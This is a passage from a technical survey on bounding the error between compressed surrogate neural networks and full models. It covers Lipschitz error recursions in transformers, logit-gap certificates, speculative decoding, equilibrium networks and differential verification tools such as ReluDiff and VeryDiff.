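An error from an early layer is multiplied by more of the later factors. As in the reduced basis method, the bound holds no matter how the surrogate computes its vectors.

If a network has 48 layers with the same constant $L$, a residual of 0.01 at each layer and no initial error, the bound is $0.01\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{47})$. Dividing 0.01 by this bound gives the counterpart of the stability constant $\alpha$.

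| $L$ | Equivalent $\alpha$ | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.0010 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.0000000000000036 | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ |

The residuals are identical in all four rows. The layers act like time steps in a simulation, where the classical bound also assumes that the error grows as fast as possible at every step.

Neural network engineers already use this recursion. *LoopQ* (2026) proves it, with one factor per pass, for looped language models, which send the text through the same layers several times. The paper uses it to study how rounding errors build up in a quantized copy, so that a better rounding method can limit them.

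### From the final vectors to a token

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The logit of token $t$ is usually the product $w_t \cdot x_K$ of a fixed vector and the final vector at the last position, so the surrogate's logit is off by at most $\|w_t\|\,e_K$. (Transformers often rescale the final vector first, which counts as one more layer.)

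Let $\Delta$ be a bound on the error in every logit. The logit of the surrogate's top token can be at most $\Delta$ lower in the full model, and any other token's logit can be at most $\Delta$ higher. The two models therefore choose the same token if the surrogate's two highest logits are more than $2\Delta$ apart. For example, if those logits are 7.0 and 6.5 and the bound is 0.1, the full model's logit is at least 6.9 for the top token and at most 6.6 for any other, so both models choose the same token. A bound of 0.3 would be too large to guarantee this. Given $\Delta$, a user could check the condition from the surrogate's logits without running the full model.

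If the last step doesn't magnify the error, the gap for the row with $L = 0.9$ must be at least 0.2, so the leading token must be at least 22 per cent more probable than the runner-up. With $L = 1.1$ the gap must be at least 19.2, which makes the leading token about 200 million times as probable as the runner-up. A bound of that size could certify a choice only when the surrogate assigns almost all the probability to one token.

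### How strongly a transformer can magnify an error

Transformers have two main kinds of component. One is a small network that acts on each token's vector separately. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of its matrices and of the simple functions between them. The other is attention, which replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors, which makes attention's Lipschitz constant hard to bound.

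Three tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let the numbers be $q$, $s$ and $-s$, and let the first token weight each token in proportion to the exponential of the product of their numbers. Its new value is

$$\frac{e^{q^2}q + e^{qs}s - e^{-qs}s}{e^{q^2} + e^{qs} + e^{-qs}}.$$

Near $q = 0$, this changes by $(1+2s^2)/3$ per unit of $q$, which is 67 when $s$ is 10 and 6,667 when $s$ is 100. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, no single constant works for all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the proofs for standard dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant but has a local one around any input.

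In practice the vectors are bounded, because a model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, make this point and quote a bound for one attention unit acting on $n$ vectors of length at most $r$:

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_v\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2 r^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

The matrices $W_v$ and $A$ come from training. Meyer and colleagues mention that vectors in BERT, an early language model, reach lengths of around 30. For vectors of that length, 1,000 tokens and matrices of norm 1, the bound for a single attention unit is about 99,000. Some inputs attain the $\sqrt{n}$ growth rate for moderate $n$, so that growth is not just slack in the proof. A second bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it grows exponentially with $r^2$, so it helps only when the vectors are short.

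Transformers create another difficulty by adding each component's output to its input, which gives $x + \text{block}(x)$. Engineers call this a residual connection, although it has nothing to do with the residual in an error bound. If the block has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, as it does when the block returns its input unchanged. Luo and colleagues give the general rule, $1 + L_{\text{block}}$. A bound calculated this way is never below 1 per layer, so it can't establish the favourable case with $L = 0.9$ even if the network shrinks errors. With blocks of constant 1, it gives the table's last row.

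In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the constant through the network's design and training. They replaced the sum with a weighted average, which has constant 1 if the block does. They also rescaled attention and removed the normalization layers that usually keep training stable. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix that could magnify a vector by more than a set limit. They multiplied and added the constants of the parts to get a bound on the whole network's constant.

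This worked well on a small scale. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60 per cent accuracy with a bound below 2, and predicted the text better than a published six-layer baseline, which may not have been carefully tuned. For a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, the results were very different:

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound for the network | Accuracy | Largest number in the internal vectors |
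|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. Its Lipschitz bound is useless for certification because it allows a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place of the input to change the output by as much as $10^{248}$.

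The network almost certainly doesn't behave like that. The calculation first limits how large the internal vectors can get, then uses this limit to bound each attention layer. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number in the vectors was only 160, so Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. The size of the vectors doesn't directly measure sensitivity, but a loose limit on it inflates every later bound. Newhouse and colleagues didn't apply the tighter methods that exist, so the network's true constant could be far smaller than $10^{264}$, though computing it exactly is a hard problem for networks in general.

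### Constants that hold only nearby

The recursion does not need a constant that holds for all inputs, and *LoopQ* assumes one only on the straight line between the two models' vectors. The developer doesn't know where the full model's vector $x_k$ is, but can look for a constant $L_k$ that holds within some radius $\rho_k$ of the surrogate's vector $y_k$. If the two models start from the same text, $e_0 = 0$, so $x_0$ is inside the first radius and the recursion bounds $e_1$. If this bound is below $\rho_1$, the second local constant applies too, and so on through the network. If the bound exceeds the radius at any step, the certificate fails, much as the nonlinear reduced basis bound fails when $\tau$ is above 1. Programs that prove agreement over a whole region follow sets of vectors through the layers in a similar way.

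Newer work gives sharper local constants for attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, compute theirs from the attention weights that the input actually produces. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights that a token gives to others, the weights respond to small changes in the matching scores by a factor of at most

$$p_1\,(1 - p_1 + p_2).$$

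The factor is largest, at 0.5, when a token divides its attention equally between two others. It falls to about 0.02 when 99 per cent goes to one of them and 1 per cent to the other. Spreading attention evenly over many tokens also makes it small. On a large vision transformer, the formula overestimated the true factor by 3.5 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the best earlier formula. Yudin and colleagues used the formula in a bound for the whole attention unit, which was tighter than previous bounds on the vision models they tried.

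This is progress on one part of one layer, but the formula describes sensitivity at a single point, and a certificate needs a limit on sensitivity throughout a neighbourhood. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity guarantees such a neighbourhood, but someone still has to calculate its radius. The factor for attention also multiplies the squared size of the matrix of input vectors. A certificate must also account for the small network, the addition of the input, and all the other layers.

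### Error growth in real networks

Measured error growth in compressed language models is closer to the rows near $L = 1$ than to the last row. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the error that quantization introduces at each layer from the error that arrives from earlier layers. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the middle layers amplified the incoming error. In the larger ones, most layers preserved it or slightly reduced it, with isolated peaks. The results for larger models are encouraging, but the measurement requires running the original and quantized models on the same text. It also covers only the errors that occurred, which may lie in directions that the network amplifies little.

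*NanoZK* (2026) uses a measured constant in the recursion. To let a provider prove cryptographically that it ran a particular model, the project replaces some of the network's functions with lookup tables. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, the measured factor was about 1.05 per layer. The calculated limit on the final error is 0.0035 if the tables add an error of at most 0.00015 at each layer. Over 1,000 texts, the median error at the last layer stayed below 0.004. The agreement is good, but nobody has proved the factor, so this limit is only an error indicator. With the same factor, 48 layers and residuals of 0.01, the limit would be 1.9, which would require a gap of nearly 4.

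Error grows faster in looped models because each new pass starts from vectors that already contain the previous pass's error. *LoopQuant* (2026) ran original and quantized copies side by side on school mathematics problems. With conventional quantization, the error exceeded 1.2 times the size of the original vectors for several layers after the first pass ended.

Even a proved factor below 1 may not produce a useful number. Some hybrid language models have layers with a running memory that fades as the model reads. If each step multiplies the old error by at most $a < 1$ and rounding adds at most $\delta$, the error never exceeds $\delta/(1-a)$, however long the text. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) proves a bound of this kind and finds that it is loose in practice. The formula also implies that rounding should most affect the layers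 whose memory fades slowly, but the experiments did not confirm this, so the bound was not a good guide to which layers need more bits.

### The work of computing a residual

The heated plate's residual takes little work to compute because the computer can store the necessary products in advance. Stored products aren't enough for a transformer's layers. If the lifted vector is $y = Uz$, with $z$ short, the computer can prepare the product $WU$ for the first matrix $W$ of a layer. But the layer then applies a nonlinear function to each of the thousands of numbers in $WUz$, so the computer has to work with all of them. Stored products can handle polynomial equations, but the functions in a transformer are not polynomials.

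Computing $r_k$ exactly therefore means running the full layer $F_k$ on $y_k$, and doing this for every layer takes as much arithmetic as running the full model. It can take less time, because the surrogate has already supplied every $y_k$ and a computer can evaluate all 48 layers at once instead of one after another. With enough hardware, the check takes about as long as one layer. But it gives only a limit on the distance to the full model's answer, which the same amount of arithmetic, done in order, would compute directly.

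Quantized copies can avoid this problem. If $W$ is an original matrix and $\widetilde{W}$ its rounded version, their effects on a vector $y$ differ by at most $\|W - \widetilde{W}\|\,\|y\|$. The developer computes $\|W - \widetilde{W}\|$ once and needs only the length of $y$ for each new input. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rounded in steps of 0.001, gives a norm of about 0.037, while the difference for a typical vector is about 0.018 times the vector's length. The bound for a single matrix is therefore only about twice the typical error. Combining the matrices in a layer makes the bound looser, but the main obstacle for this kind of surrogate is now stability rather than the amount of computation.

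Developers already use speculative decoding, a method that checks a small model against a large one. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each one the hardware has to read all of the model's weights from memory. In speculative decoding, a small draft model first writes several tokens. The full model then processes them in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position. It can compute these in parallel because the draft supplies the text on which each position depends.

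If both models always take the most probable token, the program keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and inserts the full model's token there. For random sampling, the program uses a rule that preserves the full model's probabilities. Suppose the draft model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the full model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program accepts a drafted A with probability $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ and always accepts a drafted B. It replaces every rejected A with B. The output is A with probability $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ and B with probability $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, the same as the full model's probabilities.

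If the full model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8, independently, then a draft of four tokens yields an average of 3.4 tokens per pass, including the one the full model adds. The probability of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, so a closer surrogate saves more time. A poor surrogate makes the method slower but doesn't change the distribution of the output.

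Speculative decoding needs no error bound, because the full model checks every token before it is accepted. That makes it more reliable than a residual bound would be, but it does not help someone who wants to stop running the full model. It reduces waiting time but slightly increases the full model's arithmetic, because some drafted tokens are rejected.

### Surrogates without matching states

The residual requires vectors $y_k$ for every layer of the full model, which many surrogates don't supply. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce a network. The first describes each layer's vector $h$ by a shorter one, $q = U^T(h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average vector and $U$ contains a few directions found from data. The developer can lift $q$ to a full-length vector, $Uq + \mu$, and compute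 a residual. But this method mainly tests whether short vectors would be enough, and it still requires the original network. The second uses the lengths found this way to design a new, smaller network. This saves memory, but the new network's vectors have their own meaning, and the design doesn't include a way to lift them.

A developer could fit a lifting map to examples. Any map gives a valid bound, but a poor one gives large residuals even if the surrogate's answers are excellent. If the surrogate has 12 layers and the full model has 48, the developer would also have to make up vectors for the missing layers. Computing them with the full model's own layers would give zero residual everywhere except at the end, where the mismatch with the surrogate's answer would be the true error. But that requires running the full model, which the surrogate is meant to avoid.

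If the surrogate returns only text, it provides no vectors to lift. If the full model is available only through a company's online service, outsiders don't know the layers $F_k$ and can't compute a residual for any surrogate. A shortened test or a scaling law produces no answer to substitute into the layer equations.

### Sampled tokens and tools

So far the two models have processed the same text. When they generate text, each chosen token becomes part of the next input, and a tiny error can change which token ranks first. If the top two logits are 2.00 and 1.99, an error of 0.01 is enough. The next inputs then differ by a whole token, so the small-error argument has to start again from a large $e_0$.

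If both models always pick the leading token and the gap condition holds at every step, the two texts are identical. If the condition fails at any step, the rest of the text has no certificate unless running the full model at that step gives the same token.

Random sampling is harder. If each logit differs by at most $\Delta$ between the two models, the total variation distance between their predictions can be as large as $\tanh(\Delta/2)$, which is 5 per cent for $\Delta = 0.1$. The models could then pick different tokens one time in twenty, even if they share their random numbers in the best possible way. In the worst case, the chance that they write the same 100 tokens is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 per cent. The two texts might still mean the same thing, but a distance between vectors doesn't measure meaning.

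Some transformers contain similar jumps within their layers. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, and a slight change in the router's scores can send the token to different ones. A Lipschitz bound can't hold across that switch, so the developer has to show that the router's choice stays the same.

Tools add discontinuities from outside the network. A model that acts as an agent may write a search query or a command and then read the reply. If one digit differs, the tool may return an unrelated page or change the wrong file. No Lipschitz constant holds for arbitrary computer programs, so the certificate holds only if the surrogate and the large model write exactly the same query or command and the tool gives both the same reply.

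### Equilibrium networks

One kind of network does have a residual that takes little work to check. A deep equilibrium network applies the same layer over and over until its vector stops changing. Its answer comes from the solution $z^*$ of

$$z^* = F(z^*, x),$$

where $x$ is the input. For any guess $z$, the residual is $\|F(z,x) - z\|$. Suppose that $F$ multiplies differences between vectors by at most $q < 1$. Then

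$$\|z - z^*\| \le \|z - F(z,x)\| + \|F(z,x) - F(z^*,x)\| \le \|z - F(z,x)\| + q\,\|z - z^*\|,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\|z - z^*\| \le \frac{\|F(z,x) - z\|}{1-q}.$$

This bound has the same form as the heated plate's, with $1-q$ as the stability constant. The residual is also at most $(1+q)$ times the error, so the effectivity never exceeds $(1+q)/(1-q)$.

For example, let $F(z) = 0.5\tanh(z) + 0.5$. The slope of $\tanh$ is never above 1, so $q = 0.5$. If a surrogate outputs $z = 0.8$, the residual is $0.832 - 0.8 = 0.032$ and the error bound is 0.064. The true solution is 0.844, so the error is 0.044 and the effectivity is about 1.5. Computing the bound took one evaluation of $F$. The bound holds for any estimate of $z$, including one from a much smaller network.

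Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. In *Q-DEQ*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study equilibrium networks that forecast weather, electricity use and traffic. Standard solvers for these networks had default limits of 15 to 25 steps, while checking an answer takes one more pass through the layer. Yang and colleagues stop their solver when the residual falls below a thousandth of the size of $F(z,x)$, which happened for 73 to 100 per cent of the inputs, depending on the dataset. Their layer is an ordinary transformer layer with no proven $q$, so the residual is only an indicator of the error. They also distinguish the accuracy of the solution from the quality of the forecast. In some settings fewer than half the inputs reached the tolerance, but most changes to the solver's settings altered the forecast error by no more than 0.3 per cent.

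Without $q < 1$, the residual can be small while the error is large. For example, the equation $z = \tanh(2z)$ has three solutions, 0 and about $\pm 0.96$. A guess near one of them has a small residual, but the full model's solver may have converged to another. A certificate then has to specify which solution counts as the full model's answer.

Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, deals with this by starting from a known solution for one input and following it as the input gradually changes to the new one. At each step, the program verifies that the solution stays inside a tube that contains no other solution. This requires a bound on how much the layer's derivatives vary and a bound on the inverse of the linearized equation. The second bound plays the same role as the stability constant in nonlinear reduced basis problems. Within a fixed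 budget, the program returns either a certified answer or "inconclusive". The method can also follow a solution through a fold, a point where two solutions merge and no $q$ below 1 can exist.

Lean 4, a proof-checking program, has verified the central mathematics. But the user has to supply the bounds, and Borisevich says the remaining step is to find an efficient way to construct them for a nontrivial family of equilibrium networks. Older designs avoid the problem by restricting the weights so that there is only one solution. A developer can't add that guarantee afterwards to a network with unrestricted weights.

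*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) applies model reduction to these networks. It projects a network onto fewer variables, as the reduced basis method does, and proves that errors in the smaller network still die out at the same rate, whatever its size. This guarantee doesn't bound the difference between the two networks' answers, which the paper examines through numerical examples.

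Large language models usually have a fixed stack of different layers, and their output isn't the solution of a fixed-point equation. Looped models are closer to solving one because they reuse their layers, but they typically stop after a set number of passes, whether or not the vectors have stopped changing.

### Attempts to transfer the bound

Nobody seems to have published an a posteriori bound that certifies individual answers of a compressed large language model without running the original. Ernst and colleagues leave extending their residual bounds to nonlinear equations for future work, and a transformer's equations are strongly nonlinear. Several studies have carried over parts of the method, though.

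*A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error* (2025) compresses networks whose layers contain linear recurrences, which engineers have long known how to reduce. It derives an upper bound on the change in the network's output and chooses the reduced layers to make that bound small. For instance, the bound suggests keeping more variables in the early layers. In practice, the paper recommends using the bound only to propose how to divide the variables among the layers, then choosing the final division by performance on validation data.

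*Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) uses the dual problem that sharpens output bounds in the reduced basis method. A neural ODE is a network with continuous depth instead of separate layers, and an ordinary layered network approximates it. The study weights each residual by how much it affects the quantity of interest, and adds layers where the weighted residual is large.

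The same idea applied to a compressed transformer would estimate the change in one logit as

$$\text{change} \approx \sum_k g_{k+1} \cdot \big(F_k(y_k) - y_{k+1}\big),$$

where $g_{k+1}$ is the gradient of that logit with respect to the vectors after layer $k+1$. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this sum, whereas the recursion always adds them at full size. The estimate could therefore be much closer to the truth. But it leaves out terms of higher order in the error, and in the neural ODE study too there is a remainder, cubic in the unknown error. Without a limit on those terms the sum is an indicator, and computing it for a transformer still means running every full layer.

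In *LAWS*, Magarshak (2026) makes the most direct claim to have solved the problem. The proposed system keeps a library of small surrogates, or "experts", each built around one recorded input $n^*$. It sends a new query to a suitable expert if there is one, and to the full model otherwise. Magarshak argues that every expert can be certified from the full model's weights alone, without running the model again.

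The proof goes from the full model's answer at $x$ to its answer at $n^*$, then to the expert's answer at $n^*$, and finally to the expert's answer at $x$. Let $\Lambda$ be a Lipschitz constant of the full model, $C_E$ the largest distance between the vectors of any two tokens, and $\varepsilon$ the expert's error at $n^*$. If the expert is no more sensitive than the full model, the three steps add up to

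$$\|\text{full model}(x) - \text{expert}(x)\| \le \varepsilon + 2\Lambda C_E.$$

The underlying theorem accounts only for the first token at which two texts differ, but later differences also enter the network. Using the largest difference at any position fixes this step, and $C_E$ still bounds that difference.

The bound is useful if it is below the error $\delta$ that the user can accept, which requires $\Lambda < (\delta - \varepsilon)/(2C_E)$. Magarshak computes $\Lambda$ as a product over layers, with the factor

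$$\left(1 + L_{\text{attn}}\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon_{\text{LN}}}\right)\left(1 + \|W_{\text{MLP}}\|\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon_{\text{LN}}}\right)$$

for each one. Here $L_{\text{attn}}$ and $\|W_{\text{MLP}}\|$ are the constants of the attention unit and the small network, and $\gamma/\varepsilon_{\text{LN}}$ limits how much the normalization step can magnify a difference. If all three are as low as 1, the factor is 4, and 48 layers give about $8 \times 10^{28}$. In real transformers $\varepsilon_{\text{LN}}$ is typically a tiny number such as 0.00001, so with $\gamma = 1$ the same calculation gives about $10^{480}$. The study doesn't report $\Lambda$ for any actual model.

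A better calculation of $\Lambda$ wouldn't make the certificate useful, because the condition can hold only for a full model whose output hardly depends on its input. By the same theorem, the full model's answers to any two texts differ by at most $\Lambda C_E$, which is less than $\delta/2$ when the condition holds. So if the full model's two leading logits are at least $\delta$ apart for one text, it must choose the same token for every text. Such a model doesn't need a library, since one stored answer would do for all queries.

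Magarshak acknowledges that $\Lambda$ can grow exponentially with depth, but expects the sensitivity on ordinary text to be far lower. For real systems, Magarshak proposes calibrating the limits empirically. That may well make a useful cache, but its accuracy would then rest on tested inputs instead of a guarantee derived from the weights.

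## Proving that two networks agree over a region

A developer who has the weights of both networks can do without a residual. The developer proves once that the full model $f$ and the surrogate $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every input in a set $R$, such as all images within a few shades per pixel of a given photograph. The surrogate can then answer any input in $R$ without another run of the full model or a check of each answer. Specialists call this equivalence verification. Since $R$ usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, verification programs calculate with whole sets of inputs at once.

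### Following a set of inputs through two networks

The simplest such calculation, interval propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

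$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. The true maximum is 2. Interval propagation gives a higher bound because it maximizes each neuron separately, although the first is largest when $x_2 = 1$ and the second when $x_2 = 0$.

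Now suppose that compression changes one weight from 1 to 0.9:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, 0.9x_1 - x_2).$$

By the same method, $g$ lies between 0 and 2.9. Subtracting the two intervals puts $f - g$ between $-2.9$ and 3, which is too wide to be useful. Bounding the difference directly gives a much tighter interval. The networks' first neurons are identical. The inputs to their second neurons differ by $0.1x_1$, which is between 0 and 0.1, and ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. So $f - g$ is between 0 and 0.1 throughout the region. The difference reaches 0.1 at $(1,0)$, where $f = 2$ and $g = 1.9$.

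In a deeper network, let $W$ and $W'$ be the two models' matrices at some layer, and $x$ and $x'$ the vectors that enter it. Then

$$Wx - W'x' = (W - W')\,x + W'(x - x').$$

The first term is the difference that the changed weights introduce, and the second is the difference carried over from earlier layers. The error recursion for transformers has the same two parts, but it multiplies Lipschitz constants, one worst-case factor for each layer. Here the program instead calculates a range for every neuron.

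A zonotope makes these ranges tighter by recording which numbers depend on the same input. It writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that vary between $-1$ and 1. In the example, $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5s_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5s_2$, so $x_1 - x_2 = 0.5s_1 - 0.5s_2$. Sums and matrix products stay exact. ReLU does not, if its input $t$ can have either sign. For $t$ between $-1$ and 1, ReLU lies in a band between $0.5t$ and $0.5t + 0.5$, so the program writes it as $0.5t + 0.25 + 0.25s_3$, where the new symbol $s_3$ stands for the unknown position in the band. The output of $f$ becomes

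$$1.25 + 0.75s_1 + 0.25s_2 + 0.25s_3,$$

which lies between 0 and 2.5.

Zonotopes alone still cannot prove that a network equals its own copy. When the program subtracts the two outputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$ cancel, but each copy has its own $s_3$, so the difference could be anything from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. (Athavale and colleagues use a band twice as wide and get $-1$ to $1$.) A program that tracks the difference itself gets exactly zero, because the difference starts at zero and nothing adds to it. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) ran this test on two verification programs designed for single networks. One could not prove the copies equal however long it ran, and the other ran out of time after several hours. Their own program proved it in less than a second.

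### From ReluDiff to differential zonotopes

ReluDiff pairs the neurons of the two networks and bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer. If the final range is too wide, it tests some inputs from the region for a violation of the limit. If it finds none, it divides the region and repeats the analysis on each part. In smaller regions, more neurons stay on one side of zero, where ReLU doesn't loosen the bounds. ReluDiff ends with a proof, a counterexample or no decision. In one example, Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of a tiny network to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately put the change in output between $-25.76$ and 22.93, while a single pass of ReluDiff put it between $-0.53$ and 6.81. On larger networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other program in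 the comparison proved more than 413. Within the year, the same three researchers improved on it with NeuroDiff, which approximates the differences more finely.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combined this idea with zonotopes in a program named VeryDiff. It carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for their difference. Each neuron in a pair can be always active, always inactive or undecided over the region, so there are nine combinations. VeryDiff handles six of them without adding error to the difference.

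The surrogates were pruned networks without 5 to 30 per cent of their neurons. The aircraft networks have five inputs and 250 hidden neurons. The digit networks have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and up to 3,072 hidden neurons. Each region surrounds one reference image. Either every pixel can change by a few units, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels can take any value while the rest stay fixed. VeryDiff had two minutes for each question on an ordinary desktop processor:

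| Networks | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Proved by the best other program | Median speed-up over that program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5 layers of 50 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 | 121 | 15 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 100 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 | 175 | 517 |
| Digits, up to 3 layers of 1,024 (one output only) | 1,089 | 457 | 242 | 390 | 410 | 4.5 |

The speed-ups cover only questions both programs solved, and the speed-up of 517 is probably too high, because the other program's settings reserved 80 per cent of its time for a preparatory step. The refutations are useful too. For half the aircraft questions, VeryDiff supplies an input in the region where the pruned network's outputs differ from the original's by more than the permitted 0.05.

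Deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for deciding whether they always choose the same class. A counterexample is quick to check, but the time known methods take to rule one out can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Teuber and colleagues also note that none of the available equivalence programs comes with a principled argument that rounding errors in its own floating-point arithmetic won't invalidate its results, so they left quantized networks out of their tests.

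### The same class, where the full model is confident

As with a language model's tokens, a bound on the difference in scores proves that two networks choose the same class only if the leading score is far enough ahead. Pruning nearly always moves the boundary between classes slightly, so proving that two classifiers agree everywhere in a large region is usually impossible. Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking the difference slowed attempts at such proofs.

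They therefore ask for agreement only on inputs where the full model gives its chosen class a probability of at least $\delta$. Every other class then has a probability of at most $1 - \delta$. Since the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores $z_i$ and $z_j$,

$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$ the gap is at least 2.197, so the surrogate chooses the same class if none of its scores is off by more than 1.09. But a user who runs only the surrogate doesn't know how confident the full model is. The developer can instead swap the two networks in the proof, so that the condition depends on the surrogate's confidence.

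Teuber and colleagues tried this on classifiers of particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where small networks are useful because the hardware has to classify jets in real time. The classifiers have 16 inputs and at most 160 hidden neurons. The regions are far larger than those around single images, and the largest let every input vary by three standard deviations. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 cases, compared with 18 for the leading general-purpose program, and was a median of 325 times faster where both succeeded. Some of these proofs cover very little, because they hold only where the full model's confidence is at least 0.9999999. Some pairs don't agree. For example, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons from one classifier cut its accuracy from 75 to about 35 per cent, even after further training.

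A result proved for the surrogate can also apply to the full model. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies the same rule throughout a region around an input. If the pruned network's leading class stays ahead by more than twice the limit on how much the two networks' scores can differ, the full network makes the same choice throughout the region. A developer could then prove something about the larger network by studying the smaller one, but finding the limit requires analyzing both.

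### Larger networks in 2026

Verification works on larger networks when the surrogate is an especially close copy. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that work on encrypted data, so that a company can process a customer's input without seeing it. The encryption permits additions and multiplications but not ReLU, so engineers keep all the weights and replace each activation function with a polynomial. The polynomial is accurate only within a chosen interval and grows without bound outside it.

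Engineers usually choose these intervals by running the network on sample data, so the surrogate works well on similar data. Kern and colleagues searched for small changes to ordinary images that would push some neuron out of its interval. In one image classifier, they found changes that ruined the output for about 47 per cent of the images, even though the surrogate had agreed with the network on the samples. To prevent this, they prove an interval for every neuron that holds for all permitted inputs, fit the polynomials to those intervals, and then use VeryDiff to bound the remaining difference.

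The networks have between 64 and 10,300 neurons, and the bounds cover the whole input space. The table gives results for digits and for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but polynomials can approximate it more closely.

| Network | Proved limit on the difference | Outputs seen on the data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
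| Digits, 1,024 neurons, GELU | 0.0003 | −19 to 25 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Digits, 1,024 neurons, ReLU | 2.9 | −32 to 20 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR10, about 3,100 neurons, GELU | 19 | −15 to 20 | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR10, about 3,100 neurons, ReLU | 111 | −13 to 16 | 76.3% | 76.3% |

In the last row, the surrogate is as accurate as the original, but the proved limit is nearly four times the range of outputs. Depth and the type of input matter as well as size. A network of 5,500 neurons that predicts the remaining life of machinery, with outputs up to 635, had a limit of 3.9. Kern and colleagues trained the networks in a way that encourages tight limits, and they expect loose limits for the deeper networks common in image recognition.

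Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, divide a problem by the sign of the difference between paired neurons instead of the sign of a single neuron's input. They apply this to one network with two similar inputs, as do Athavale and colleagues, who raised the size of network they could handle from 15 to 500 neurons. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present software that can verify a network whose weights vary within limits, with a probabilistic mode for problems too hard to prove. Memory is a practical obstacle, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) finds that when a program keeps dividing the problem, adjustable settings for each neuron, not the weights, take up most of the memory.

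In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue that a limit for every input is often too strict, since one rare exception is enough to reject a good compressed network. They track the difference as ReluDiff does, filling in zeros where pruning has removed neurons, and then certify that the limit holds for at least a stated share of the region. In their small example, $x$ is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1, and the difference lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. Their formula guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 for 23.6 per cent of inputs, compared with 13.9 per cent from an older formula. Solving the two inequalities directly gives a share of at least 77.8 per cent, so the new formula is still very conservative. The share is also measured by volume, and most of the volume of a set of images may be random noise that no user will submit.

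### What this would take for a language model

Size is one obstacle. Even GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers, and each produces a separate value for every token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore involves nearly 37 million neuron values, about 3,600 times as many as in the largest network that Kern and colleagues analysed. This count excludes attention.

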